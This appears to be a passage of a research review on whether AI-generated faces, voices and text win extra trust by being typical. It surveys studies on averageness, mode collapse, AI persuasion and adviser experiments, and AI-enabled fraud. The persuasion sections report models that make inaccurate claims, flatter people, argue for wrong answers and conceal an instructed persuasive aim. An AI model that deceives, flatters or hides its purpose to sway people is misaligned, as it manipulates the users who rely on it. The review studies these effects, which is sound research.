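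These results support the first two claims in the chain for faces from both kinds of generator, including a diffusion model, which cannot have used StyleGAN2's form of truncation. They also differ from what Boudníková and Kleisner's figures imply, possibly because the studies used different real faces. Ivory and Nightingale took theirs from the collection used to train StyleGAN2, so the generator's average face should have been close to the average of the real ones.

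Averageness was less consistently linked to trust. Ivory and Nightingale estimated how much trust ratings changed with averageness in each of 24 groups (the eight combinations of sex and race for each of the three sources). More average faces were trusted significantly more in ten groups and significantly less in one, real East Asian men. The other 13 groups showed no clear effect. Of the ten positive results, five were for StyleGAN2 faces, three for Firefly faces and two for real faces. Chance should produce one or two significant results in 24 tests, so the relationship is real in at least one group. But only five results, four of them for StyleGAN2 faces, would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

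The relationship between averageness and trust varied with the race of the face at least as much as with its source. In all six groups of Black faces, trust rose with averageness, by 0.22 to 0.43 points on the seven-point scale for each standard deviation. In the six East Asian groups, the average change was −0.04 points. Raters' unfamiliarity with East Asian faces does not easily explain this difference. If most of the raters were White, unfamiliarity should also have weakened the effect for Black faces, where it was most consistent.

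Averageness did not predict whether people could detect AI faces in any of the 24 groups. This agrees with Miller and colleagues' finding that viewers did not use averageness to decide whether a face was real. The result also makes it less likely that averageness raises trust simply by making AI faces look real.

### How much of the trust gap averageness explains

Ivory and Nightingale's figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the extra trust in AI faces comes from averageness, which they did not calculate themselves. The extra trust that averageness should produce is the difference in averageness multiplied by the change in trust per unit of averageness. This can be compared with the gap that McGuire and colleagues measured. Across all 1,200 faces, one standard deviation of distance is about 0.013, so StyleGAN2's faces are 0.0067/0.013 ≈ 0.5 standard deviations more average than real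 ones. The slopes in the table are simple averages over the eight combinations of sex and race.

| | StyleGAN2 | Firefly |
|---|---|---|
| Extra averageness (standard deviations) | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Trust points per standard deviation, within that generator's faces | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Extra trust expected from averageness | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Extra trust measured | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Share explained | about 45% | about 11% |

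On this estimate, averageness accounts for a little under half of the trust gap for StyleGAN2 and about a ninth of it for Firefly. Sampling error alone means that the part it explains for StyleGAN2 could be anywhere from about 0.09 to 0.21 points. To explain the whole gap, each standard deviation of averageness would have to raise trust by 0.65 points for StyleGAN2 and 1.5 points for Firefly. Of the 24 groups, only StyleGAN2's White women had a slope of at least 0.65 (theirs was 0.66), and none came near 1.5.

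The estimate also depends on which faces the slope is measured on. The figure of 0.29 is roughly how much trust StyleGAN2's faces would lose if they were as unusual as real ones. The slope among real faces was only 0.07, so real faces would gain about 0.03 points by becoming as average as StyleGAN2's. That is a tenth of the StyleGAN2 gap and a twenty-fifth of the Firefly gap. In Leger and colleagues' study of ordinary photographs, trust fell by 0.142 points per standard deviation, which gives an intermediate figure of 0.07 points for StyleGAN2.

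The slopes for real and StyleGAN2 faces differ by about four times the standard error of the difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The slopes should be similar if averageness raised trust in the same way for every face. Ivory and Nightingale suspect truncation, which confines faces to the region that people find trustworthy. But a narrower range of faces does not by itself explain why the remaining differences in averageness should matter more. Alternatively, StyleGAN2 may render unusual faces badly, and people might distrust its less average faces because of subtle flaws in the image. In that case, even the 0.15 points would be partly an effect of image quality.

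The 0.15 figure may also be too low, because landmarks capture only part of what makes a face look average. They omit skin, hair and lighting. They register a smile as a change in the shape of the mouth, but an unusually broad smile and no smile at all both make a face count as less average, even though they should affect trust in opposite ways. Ivory and Nightingale themselves suggest that statistical averageness may not closely match averageness as people see it.

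These estimates could be much too low if landmark distance is an imperfect measure of averageness. If people respond to perceived averageness, and landmark distance correlates with it at r, the calculation understates both the difference in averageness and its effect on trust by a factor of r, so their product is too small by a factor of r². With r = 0.7, the estimate would double to about 0.30 points for StyleGAN2, nearly the whole gap, and to 0.15 for Firefly, less than a quarter of its gap. Nobody has reported this correlation for these faces, but Miller and colleagues' averageness ratings cover 200 of them, and their data are public.

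The comparison between the two generators depends less on such assumptions. People rated Firefly's faces about a third of a point more trustworthy than StyleGAN2's, although Firefly's were no more average by landmark distance. Averageness could explain the difference only if Firefly's faces looked more average in ways landmarks don't capture, such as smoother or more even skin. Warmer expressions, more flattering lighting and a polished stock-photo look would explain it at least as well. Typicality is therefore a weaker explanation for trust in faces from Firefly, the newer generator, than in those from StyleGAN2.

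### How uniform AI text is

Researchers usually study text by measuring how much a model's answers resemble one another, not how close each one is to a human average. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) took 100 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot and had 25 language models answer each one 50 times. It turned every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared answers using the cosine measure that Jaggy and colleagues used for voices. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about wealth and self-help, two versions of the Qwen model wrote identical ones.

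Jiang and colleagues mention that randomly paired answers scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but those pairs mostly answered different requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that this comparison makes the models look more uniform than they are, because two answers to the same request share a topic, vocabulary and format whoever writes them. They therefore looked at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those also scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some uniformity remains, but much less than the original comparison suggested.

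The two teams also disagree about the best-known example, metaphors for time. Jiang and colleagues described the answers as forming two clusters, in which time was a river or a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new answers from 15 models. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of them and weavers in 13.6%, with many rarer images making up the rest. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried. Schaeffer and colleagues do not dispute that the answers are concentrated, since rivers appeared in 90.2% of Jiang and colleagues' answers. But neither team asked people for metaphors, and people might choose rivers very often too. Without human answers, these measurements can't show that the models vary less than the people they learned from, as the first claim in the chain requires.

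Studies with a human baseline give mixed results. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (2024), Murthy, Ullman and Hu had ten language models simulate populations of different people and say, for instance, which colour they associated with each of 199 words. No model matched the variety of views found among real people, and models with preference training generally showed less variety than their counterparts without it. The models were small by today's standards, with 7 billion parameters each.

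*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* divides the rate at which two answers from a model agree by the rate at which two people's answers agree. If two answers from a model agree 60% of the time and two people picked at random agree 30% of the time, the ratio is 2. On questions from three large social surveys, three of the four chatbot models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models wrote more varied programs than people did. Further training on human answers moved the ratios towards 1, whether they started above or below it. Uniformity is therefore common, but it depends on the task and on what developers train the model to imitate.

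Karouzos, Tan and Aletras found that Olmo 3's answers lost variety in meaning, not in wording, over the course of training. Sixteen answers from the base model contained about as much variety as 3.4 completely different answers, and sixteen from the finished models about as much as 1.8. The "Think" version's stories became much more varied in vocabulary but more alike in meaning. An AI judge still preferred them to the base model's stories more than 97% of the time. Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for only 38% of the loss on one set of programming problems, but 83% on a test of following instructions.

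Post-training seems to reduce variety more in larger models. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, asked models from two families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, for stories beginning "Once upon a time". Larger base models told more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger post-trained models told less varied stories. Springer and colleagues explain that a larger model can fit its post-training examples more closely, and so copies more of their narrowness. In their experiments, adding more of these examples reduced variety further.

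However, concentrated text need not be typical of human writing, as the names of fictional characters show. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) had 20 models write thousands of stories. The chance that two characters from a model's stories shared a first name averaged 7.3%, equivalent to drawing at random from about 14 equally common names. Elara and Elias were among the most common. The paper cites research showing that language models use such names far more often than human authors do, and other work that traced one recurring pattern, involving Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one model's post-training data. A heroine named Elara is typical of AI fiction but not of human fiction, so the first claim in the chain holds here and the second fails.

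Uniformity also can't affect the trust of someone who sees only one output. A person who receives a single message from a chatbot can't know that it would have sent nearly the same words to everyone else, so only the typicality of that message could affect how much they trust it.

### Whether readers believe more probable text

*Glitter* (Černý, Kvapilíková and Cinková, 2026) cites earlier research that found machine-generated text has low surprisal overall. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives each word. The finding is nearly circular, because language models generate text by favouring words to which they give high probability. Low surprisal could still affect trust through processing fluency, the ease with which readers take in text.

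There is good evidence that predictable text is easier to read. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) tested several measures of reading ease against readers' eye movements, and surprisal, which measures how unpredictable each word is, tended to do best. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), people compared pairs of texts, one written by a human and one by AI, and found the human one easier to read only about 30% of the time. Yet they tended to assume that the easier text was the human one. Viewers in Miller and colleagues' study made a similar mistake when they took well-proportioned faces for human.

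Nobody appears to have tested directly whether making the same content more probable makes readers believe it more. The closest evidence comes from *Lost Before Translation* (2026), in which a scientific text passed from one AI to the next about a hundred times. Readers trusted the final versions more than the originals, with average trust rising from 3.56 to 4.30 for a text that began cautiously and from 3.19 to 4.36 for one that began assertively. Repeated rewriting probably does push text towards wording to which language models assign high probability. But it also removed hedges and made the cautious text sound more certain, so readers may have responded to its confidence. Their stated intentions did not change in proportion to their trust.

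A single round of AI editing may not increase trust. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), the AI-altered posts were on average 42% longer than the human-written ones, had nearly twice as many paragraphs and sounded more positive, but readers trusted both kinds almost equally. The confidence intervals were narrow, so the study did not simply miss a large effect. Ease of reading may also matter less than it seems. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), neither readability scores nor variety of vocabulary reliably predicted which language models were more persuasive. Whether their messages completed the task did predict it, though the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

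Low surprisal doesn't guarantee that people find a text easy, either. Černý and colleagues, who study administrative documents, point out that some texts are highly predictable to language models but incomprehensible to readers. A model trained on thousands of instances of a legal formula will give it a high probability, while a tenant reading it for the first time may not understand it. An experiment on credibility would therefore have to measure both how easy the text was for its readers and how probable it was for a model.

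### Voices

It is harder to say how average AI voices are. A text-to-speech service can use the same few voices for millions of recordings, but that does not make those voices typical of human speech. The generic voices in Lavan and colleagues' experiment sounded dominant, which suggests that they were not typical. Researchers could measure typicality with Jaggy and colleagues' method, by calculating each synthetic voice's average similarity to a large set of human speakers of the same sex and checking whether it is higher than those speakers' average similarity to one another.

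Jaggy and colleagues' results suggest a limit to how much typicality could raise trust. Their median listener's trust ratings correlated with typicality at 0.04, so that listener should trust a voice about 0.04 standard deviations more if it is one standard deviation more typical. If a listener's ratings of different voices have a standard deviation of about one point on a seven-point scale, the increase is about 0.04 points, whereas the Narakeet voices scored about 0.9 points higher than people speaking naturally. Even if the true correlation were five times as large, the synthetic voices would have to be about 4.5 standard deviations more typical than the human ones to explain that difference.

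## Persuasion and advice experiments

If people trust AI text by default, it should change their minds more than human text does. Persuasion experiments test this by measuring how much people's opinions change, and advice experiments by recording whether people follow a recommendation. The newest models persuade people more than human opponents do, even skilled ones. The best-supported explanation is that the models provide more information.

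### AI and human persuaders compared

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled experiments that compared language models directly with human persuaders. Seven studies met their strict criteria, with 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons. On average, the models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). Even at the top of that range, someone given an AI's arguments would end up more convinced than someone given a human's only about 53 times in 100.

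The studies covered subjects as different as vaccination, party politics and quiz questions, so a large default advantage should have shown up in this average, but a small one could easily have been missed. The earlier example, with its invented effects of typicality on trust and trust on lending, gave a combined effect of 0.045 standard deviations, which is well inside the interval.

The difference between AI and humans also varied between settings, and chance accounts for only about a quarter of the variation among the 12 results (I² = 76%). If the comparisons were about equally precise, the published figures imply that the true difference has a standard deviation of roughly 0.11 across settings. It would then be unsurprising to find an AI advantage of 0.2 in one setting and a human advantage of 0.2 in another.

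Hölbling and colleagues tested whether these differences could be explained by the model, the subject, or whether people read one message or held a conversation. None of these factors was significant by itself. A regression that combined them accounted for 82% of the variation between studies, but it fitted six coefficients to 12 results. It also implied that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were more persuasive than GPT-4. This suggests overfitting, a risk the researchers acknowledge.

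The average is also weak evidence about current models, because the search for studies ended in May 2025 and five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. An older model might have gained some trust through fluent prose and lost as much through weak arguments, which would leave no overall difference.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. Compared with an unrelated chat, discussions with randomly recruited persuaders raised agreement by 4.7 points, those with elite debaters by 8.3 and those with AI by about 13. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They had helped choose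 the policies and spent about eight paid hours researching them. In a further experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

AI text is therefore more persuasive in this setting, and volume seems to be the main reason. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. The researchers then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. By then the debaters had practised against it and studied what it would have said in their place. The unrestricted AI still beat them by 4.1 points, but the restricted AI tied with them, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

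The restricted AI still wrote in AI prose. If its typical wording added several points to its persuasive effect, it should have kept some of its lead over the debaters, unless their arguments were better by about the same amount. The restricted AI also moved opinions about twice as far as the ordinary people randomly recruited as persuaders in the first experiment. Better arguments could explain that difference, as in principle could prose that people trust more. Because the restriction changed length and speed together, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

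### What makes AI conversation persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and much larger study, varied the AI instead of its opponent. In it, 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight persuasion strategies. A prompt to focus on facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that simply told the model to be as persuasive as possible. Prompts for moral reframing, or recasting an argument in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than the simple prompt.

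Post-training mattered at least as much. The researchers trained a reward model to predict how much each reply would shift someone's opinion, then used it to choose from at least 12 replies at each turn. This added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of two open models. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in OpenAI's post-training were 3.5 points apart, slightly more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in training compute. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only about 0.4 points.

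The successful prompts and training methods all led the models to give more information. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared the eight strategies, they found that each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. Across all randomised conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness.

The same models were more persuasive when they included more specifics in their replies, which supports a cause other than typicality. Names, dates and figures are usually among the hardest words to predict, so the more persuasive conversations may have been less typical by the usual measure, although the researchers did not calculate it. They randomised the prompts and the training, but not the number of claims, which they only counted. A prompt that asks for facts may also make replies longer or more confident, so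 the density of claims is a strong candidate but not yet a proven cause. As a rough check, the coached debaters made about 1.6 more claims per conversation than before, which at 0.30 points per claim should have gained them about half a point. They gained one point, with a margin of error of 1.5, which is consistent with that prediction but also with no effect.

The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was prompted to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. In the combinations of model, prompt and training that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, nearly twice the average. The false claims do not seem to have caused the added persuasiveness, since telling one model to invent information made it less accurate but no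 more persuasive. People apparently responded to the amount of evidence and did not discount the inaccurate parts. This is one way of trusting AI text too readily, whether or not the text is typical.

GPT-4o was also 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message. Results for written messages alone are weaker and less consistent. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues gave 835 Americans short texts on ten political questions. Training a small model to imitate persuasive arguments increased its effect on opinions by 0.30 standard deviations. Further preference training, on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments, added only 0.03. This nearly reverses the 2025 result, in which imitation added almost nothing and a reward model helped. One likely reason is that the preference pairs came from the same collection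 of arguments the model had already imitated.

The same experiment also tested GPT-4, which was prompted to persuade and given details about each reader. Its texts changed opinions no more than neutral texts did (a difference of −0.01 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.22). Fluent prose from a well-known chatbot therefore had no large effect by itself, though the experiment would have missed an effect as small as typicality might plausibly produce.

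### Advisers that are always wrong

Political questions rarely have agreed answers, which makes it hard to say when someone has trusted an AI too much. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used questions with agreed answers. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The researchers assigned the adviser an answer to argue for and allowed it to say false things. On the first four questions, the adviser was right every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer.

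The table gives the percentage of participants who adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question. "Feedback" means participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

| Experiment | Feedback | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: unsure participants | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: unsure participants | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
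| 3: confident participants | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: confident participants | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant had felt unsure about, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched answers by chance. Even so, an adviser that participants knew had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of them. When participants received no feedback on the adviser's earlier answers, its record made no difference.

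The third experiment assigned feedback at random. Its fifth question was the one each student had earlier answered correctly with the most confidence. Even the adviser that had always been right now gave wrong advice, so any student who followed it gave up a right answer. With feedback, students were much warier of the adviser that had misled them. Without feedback, the adviser that had always been wrong persuaded 48% of them, and the one that had always been right persuaded 38%. This gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.35), so it does not show that people prefer bad advice, but the result suggests that students could not tell a good adviser from a bad one after four conversations.

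In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, before GPT-5 had any track record, participants adopted its answer 83% of the time when it disagreed with them. After it had given four correct answers, they did so 90% of the time, which was not a significant increase. But in the first experiment, reliance on the adviser that was never right fell from 56% to 35% over the first four questions as participants received feedback. Information about a partner's past conduct had a similar effect in the trust games with faces.

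The fourth experiment also replaced some of the AI advisers with other participants. Across all five conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed with them, people ended up with an AI adviser's answer 83% of the time and a human adviser's 65%. Where the adviser disagreed in the first conversation, the figures were 83% and 50%.

### Trust in the adviser and the strength of its arguments

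The models in these experiments had instructions to persuade and knew the subjects well, so the results may reflect the models' skill and knowledge as well as trust by default. A comparison within the third experiment helps to separate the two explanations. Some students had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint, under the heading "The LLM Assistant says", that a particular answer was correct. Without feedback, about 17% of them switched to it, compared with 44% of those who had a conversation. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 3% would switch by chance. After subtracting this, the hint alone had roughly a third of the effect of a conversation. The rest came from the model's arguments or something else in the conversation, such as the model's manner.

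Even the smaller share is not clear evidence of a special trust in AI, because the researchers did not test a hint from a person, and students who earned nothing for a correct answer may have followed any hint. Typicality is also unlikely to explain this part of the effect, since a one-line hint contains hardly any prose.

There is good evidence that students paid attention to the arguments. On the first four questions of the third experiment, an AI that disagreed with a student and gave no feedback persuaded 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. One-line hints showed no such difference (25% and 32%). But students who had resisted a false argument were no more wary of the adviser on the fifth question. This is the closest the experiments come to showing default trust in the adviser itself. Students judged each argument partly on its merits, but didn't lower their opinion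 of its source enough to change what they did.

The AI's advantage over human advisers is weaker evidence of default trust, because the humans were less knowledgeable and participants had good reason to follow them less. The humans were ordinary participants who sometimes had to defend an answer they had rejected themselves. Even when arguing for the truth, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. GPT-5's messages were also about four times as long, and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for the humans.

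In these experiments, people's ratings of an adviser also did not always match how much they relied on it. Students in the first experiment rated the adviser that was never right 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but most still took its advice on the fifth question. The fourth claim in the chain, that higher trust judgments make people easier to influence, requires ratings and reliance to be more closely related than this.

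Explanations can make people follow advice more often without improving their decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people judged whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, either alone or with an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. With explanations, people followed both right and wrong predictions more often, and their accuracy did not improve. The explanations were similar in length and reading difficulty across the three styles, so those features are unlikely to have hidden a difference between the styles. The experiment did not include explanations from humans, which may sway people just as easily.

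### The language of persuasive AI text

Several analyses from 2026 examined which features of AI writing might explain its influence. Jones and colleagues labelled 14 features in 3,563 conversations and found that misleading statements and flattery were both associated with successful persuasion. When the AI's first message contained flattery, its odds of persuading the participant were about 2.5 times as high, after allowing for how the participant had opened the conversation. Flattery may have caused this difference, or the AI may have flattered people who already seemed receptive in ways the labels missed. Flattery is not essential, however, because GPT-5 was highly persuasive despite flattering people in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

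Such associations can be misleading, as findings on expressions of understanding show. For *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) had three older language models reply to posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them and mark the replies that change their minds. Nearly all the AI replies conveyed trust in the poster, often by opening with the phrase in the paper's title, while the human replies that had changed minds rarely did. In 83% of comparisons between the two kinds of reply, crowd workers judged the AI one more likely to change the poster's view. In Jones and colleagues' conversations, however, the AI failed more often when it acknowledged the other person's point, probably because it did so more when people resisted.

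The crowd workers were guessing how the original posters would react, and the posters never saw the AI replies. If their guesses are right, the result is hard to reconcile with the typicality explanation, because readers preferred the AI text even though it was less like successful human replies in one respect. Its stock expressions of sympathy are typical of chatbots but unusual in those human replies, much as the name Elara is typical only of AI fiction.

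Models also use persuasive techniques without being asked. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth (2026) compared five models' responses in everyday conversations about information and advice with replies on Reddit. The human replies relied more on negative emotion and non-expert testimony. Poungpeth suggests that this difference may help explain why models are persuasive and seem impartial. That is plausible, but counting techniques does not show which ones change minds. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026), reportedly the first study to compare the language of human and AI persuasive texts, has the same limitation.

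### What people believe about the source

Researchers can test the effect of trust more directly by keeping the AI the same and changing what people know about it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) describes a July 2026 experiment in which 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot instructed to persuade them with facts and hide that aim. The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent label identifying it as AI. The researchers could rule out a label effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction.

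At least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI, so the label gave them almost no new information. The test of the label therefore provides little evidence about whether people would trust the same words more or less if they believed a human had written them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite more direct evidence from an experiment by Boissin and colleagues, in which conversations with an AI were about equally persuasive whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a person.

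A third group saw the AI label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the order to conceal its purpose. In this group, the chatbot's effect fell to 6.3 points. Roughly half of the persuasion therefore depended on people not knowing what the chatbot had been instructed to do. That half looks like misplaced trust in the chatbot's motives rather than its prose, and the half that remained when people knew looks more like the force of its arguments. The division is only approximate because people who expect persuasion may also examine the arguments more critically, and this group did report arguing back more in their own minds.

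General doubts about a chatbot seem to matter less than specific ones. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, had 403 Americans talk to the same GPT-4o chatbot, described as either an American or a Chinese product. People who thought it was Chinese began with less trust in its intentions but no less trust in its competence, and the conversation changed their opinions just as much. A general suspicion of the developer may be easy to set aside during a conversation, whereas people who have read the chatbot's instructions know what to look out for.

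In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), self-reported trust in AI also did not predict whether the AI persuaded people. Participants played the part of a language model in training, as a lesson in how AI works. The lesson made them harder to persuade but did not change how much they said they trusted AI. People may be unable to report the kind of trust that affects persuasion. If so, trust ratings of faces, voices and text would be less useful as warnings of influence.

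An AI label tends to lower people's opinion of content they judge without having a conversation, as it did for the headlines that Altay and Gilardi labelled. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that labels lowered accuracy ratings but had little other effect. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants preferred comments labelled as human-written to those labelled as AI-written, although they liked comments with no stated source least. Any default advantage of AI text therefore probably comes from the text itself rather than AI's reputation, at least for this kind of content.

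### Whether anyone has varied typicality

The experiments on labels, stated purposes and feedback changed what people knew about an AI without deliberately changing how it wrote. They can measure the effects of trust and suspicion, but they cannot show whether an AI's typical wording creates trust.

Other experiments did change the text, through the model's training, its persuasion strategy, the length of its messages or the style of its explanations. Any of these changes could also have made the wording more or less typical, but the researchers did not measure typicality or vary it while holding the content constant. They mostly counted how often claims, flattery and expressions of understanding occurred, rather than varying them separately, and the conversations they compared also differed in other ways.

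Typicality is therefore not among the features researchers have varied, and it could contribute slightly to any of these results. It is least needed to explain the AI's lead over elite debaters, because that lead disappeared when the AI had to write as briefly and slowly as they did.

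## Recorded misuse, and when a trusted default is manipulation

Fraudsters and propagandists already use AI-generated faces, voices and text. Researchers and police forces have counted some of the cases, and victims have lost money. But the counts can't show whether those victims trusted the AI material more than they would have trusted a stolen photograph or a human caller. Even if people do trust AI material more by default, that alone doesn't mean anyone has manipulated them.

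### AI faces on social networks

Yang, Singh and Menczer (2024), in *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces*, estimated how many Twitter (now X) accounts used faces made by GANs. They collected 254,275 accounts that were active on 1 June 2023. Software picked out 1,181 profile pictures with the eyes where GANs usually place them, and two of the researchers examined each picture. Both judged 54 of the pictures highly likely to be artificial, and 113 at least likely. From these counts, they estimated that between 0.021% and 0.044% of active accounts used such faces, or roughly 8,500 to 18,000 accounts on an ordinary day.

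These are lower bounds, because both researchers had to agree and the method doesn't work on faces from diffusion models. *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2024) applied a different method to nearly 15 million Twitter profile pictures and found a similar figure, 0.052%. We can infer little about the present from either estimate, since image generators have improved a great deal and outsiders can no longer easily repeat the count.

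Yang and colleagues also studied 1,420 fake accounts that they and another Twitter user had spotted. Three-quarters belonged to a single network that reposted messages from the same few popular accounts. The accounts in this network had about ten followers each on average, and they hardly needed anyone to trust their faces, because a repost adds to a message's count no matter who makes it. Another 246 of the fake accounts replied to people with scams that misused Elon Musk's name.

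The people running these accounts don't seem to have chosen the faces carefully. About 60% of the pictures the researchers examined had obvious faults, such as glasses that merged into the skin, and some faces did not match the sex or ethnicity the account's name suggested. Someone looking for the most trustworthy face would have rejected many of these. However, the researchers recognised fake accounts partly by such faults, so they probably missed more of the careful fakes than the careless ones.

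A portrait probably matters more on LinkedIn, where people decide whether to answer a stranger partly by looking at their profile. In 2022 Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein of the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 1,000 LinkedIn profiles with apparently AI-generated faces. NPR (2022) investigated and found that many seemed to exist only to generate sales. Later that year KrebsOnSecurity (2022), a news site about computer crime, described many fake profiles of senior executives that combined AI portraits with text copied from real people's accounts. People fooled by these profiles may have trusted the copied career details more than the face.

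Social Media Today reports that LinkedIn took action against inauthentic activity in the EU much more often in the first half of 2026. The increase could reflect more fakes or better detection. LinkedIn's efforts also cover automated comments.

### Fraud with cloned voices and other AI material

Official figures for fraud with cloned voices are incomplete. The closest US figure is in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Victims reported losing more than $5 million in 2025 to "distress" scams, in which a cloned voice imitates a relative or friend in trouble. The FBI does not give separate figures for other kinds of fraud that use cloned voices, such as fake payment orders from company executives.

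The FBI received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million (71%) of those losses, and distress scams for about 0.6%. AI-related losses were about 4% of the $20.9 billion that people reported losing to all internet crime, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). The FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, received more than a million reports of imposter scams in 2025, with losses of $3.5 billion, whether or not they involved AI.

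The figures for England, Wales and Northern Ireland are much smaller. Report Fraud's *City of London Police intelligence assessment highlights emerging fraud trends*, published in September 2026, counts 956 reports in 2025–26 in which victims identified AI as a factor, up from 193 the year before. Reported losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. These figures cover all AI-enabled fraud, and part of the rise may be because victims have become quicker to suspect AI. *When your voice is no longer proof* (Seth, 2026) notes that India has no separate national figure for voice cloning. It describes a 67-year-old man in Kolkata who sent 95,990 rupees to a caller who sounded exactly like an acquaintance.

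The true losses are probably much higher than the reported ones. Many victims never report fraud, and the FTC has estimated that fraud may have cost American consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, about sixteen times the amount they reported. Victims also can't report AI that they didn't notice. The FBI argues that many must have missed it, because investment fraud cost more than $8 billion and only $632 million of that came from complaints that mentioned AI. The gap alone doesn't prove that victims missed it, since fraudsters may not have used AI in most of the other cases. Some complaints may also mention AI because the fraudster was selling a fake AI product, not because they used AI to commit the fraud.

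Fraud records provide even less evidence about typical faces and voices, because much of the AI fraud they describe imitates particular people. British victims of AI-enabled investment fraud commonly reported videos in which trusted public figures seemed to recommend an investment. The man in Kolkata trusted a voice because it sounded like Ajoy's, and an average voice would have been useless to the caller. Such cases exploit the trust that people already have in someone they know or recognise, whereas the hypothesis concerns trust in strangers.

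Romance fraud might be better evidence of trust in strangers, since the fraudster can use an invented face. But only about 2% of American losses to romance and similar confidence fraud, a category that includes the distress scams, came from complaints that mentioned AI. The share could be low because few romance fraudsters use AI, or because victims can't tell when a portrait is artificial, as the rating studies would suggest.

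### Why deceivers use AI

Even a complete record of AI fraud would not show that trustworthy-looking material caused the losses, because deceivers have other reasons to use it. AI material is cheap and quick to produce. A generated face belongs to no real person who might see it on a fake profile and complain. Language models also let one person run many more conversations, which the FBI gives as a reason investment fraudsters use them.

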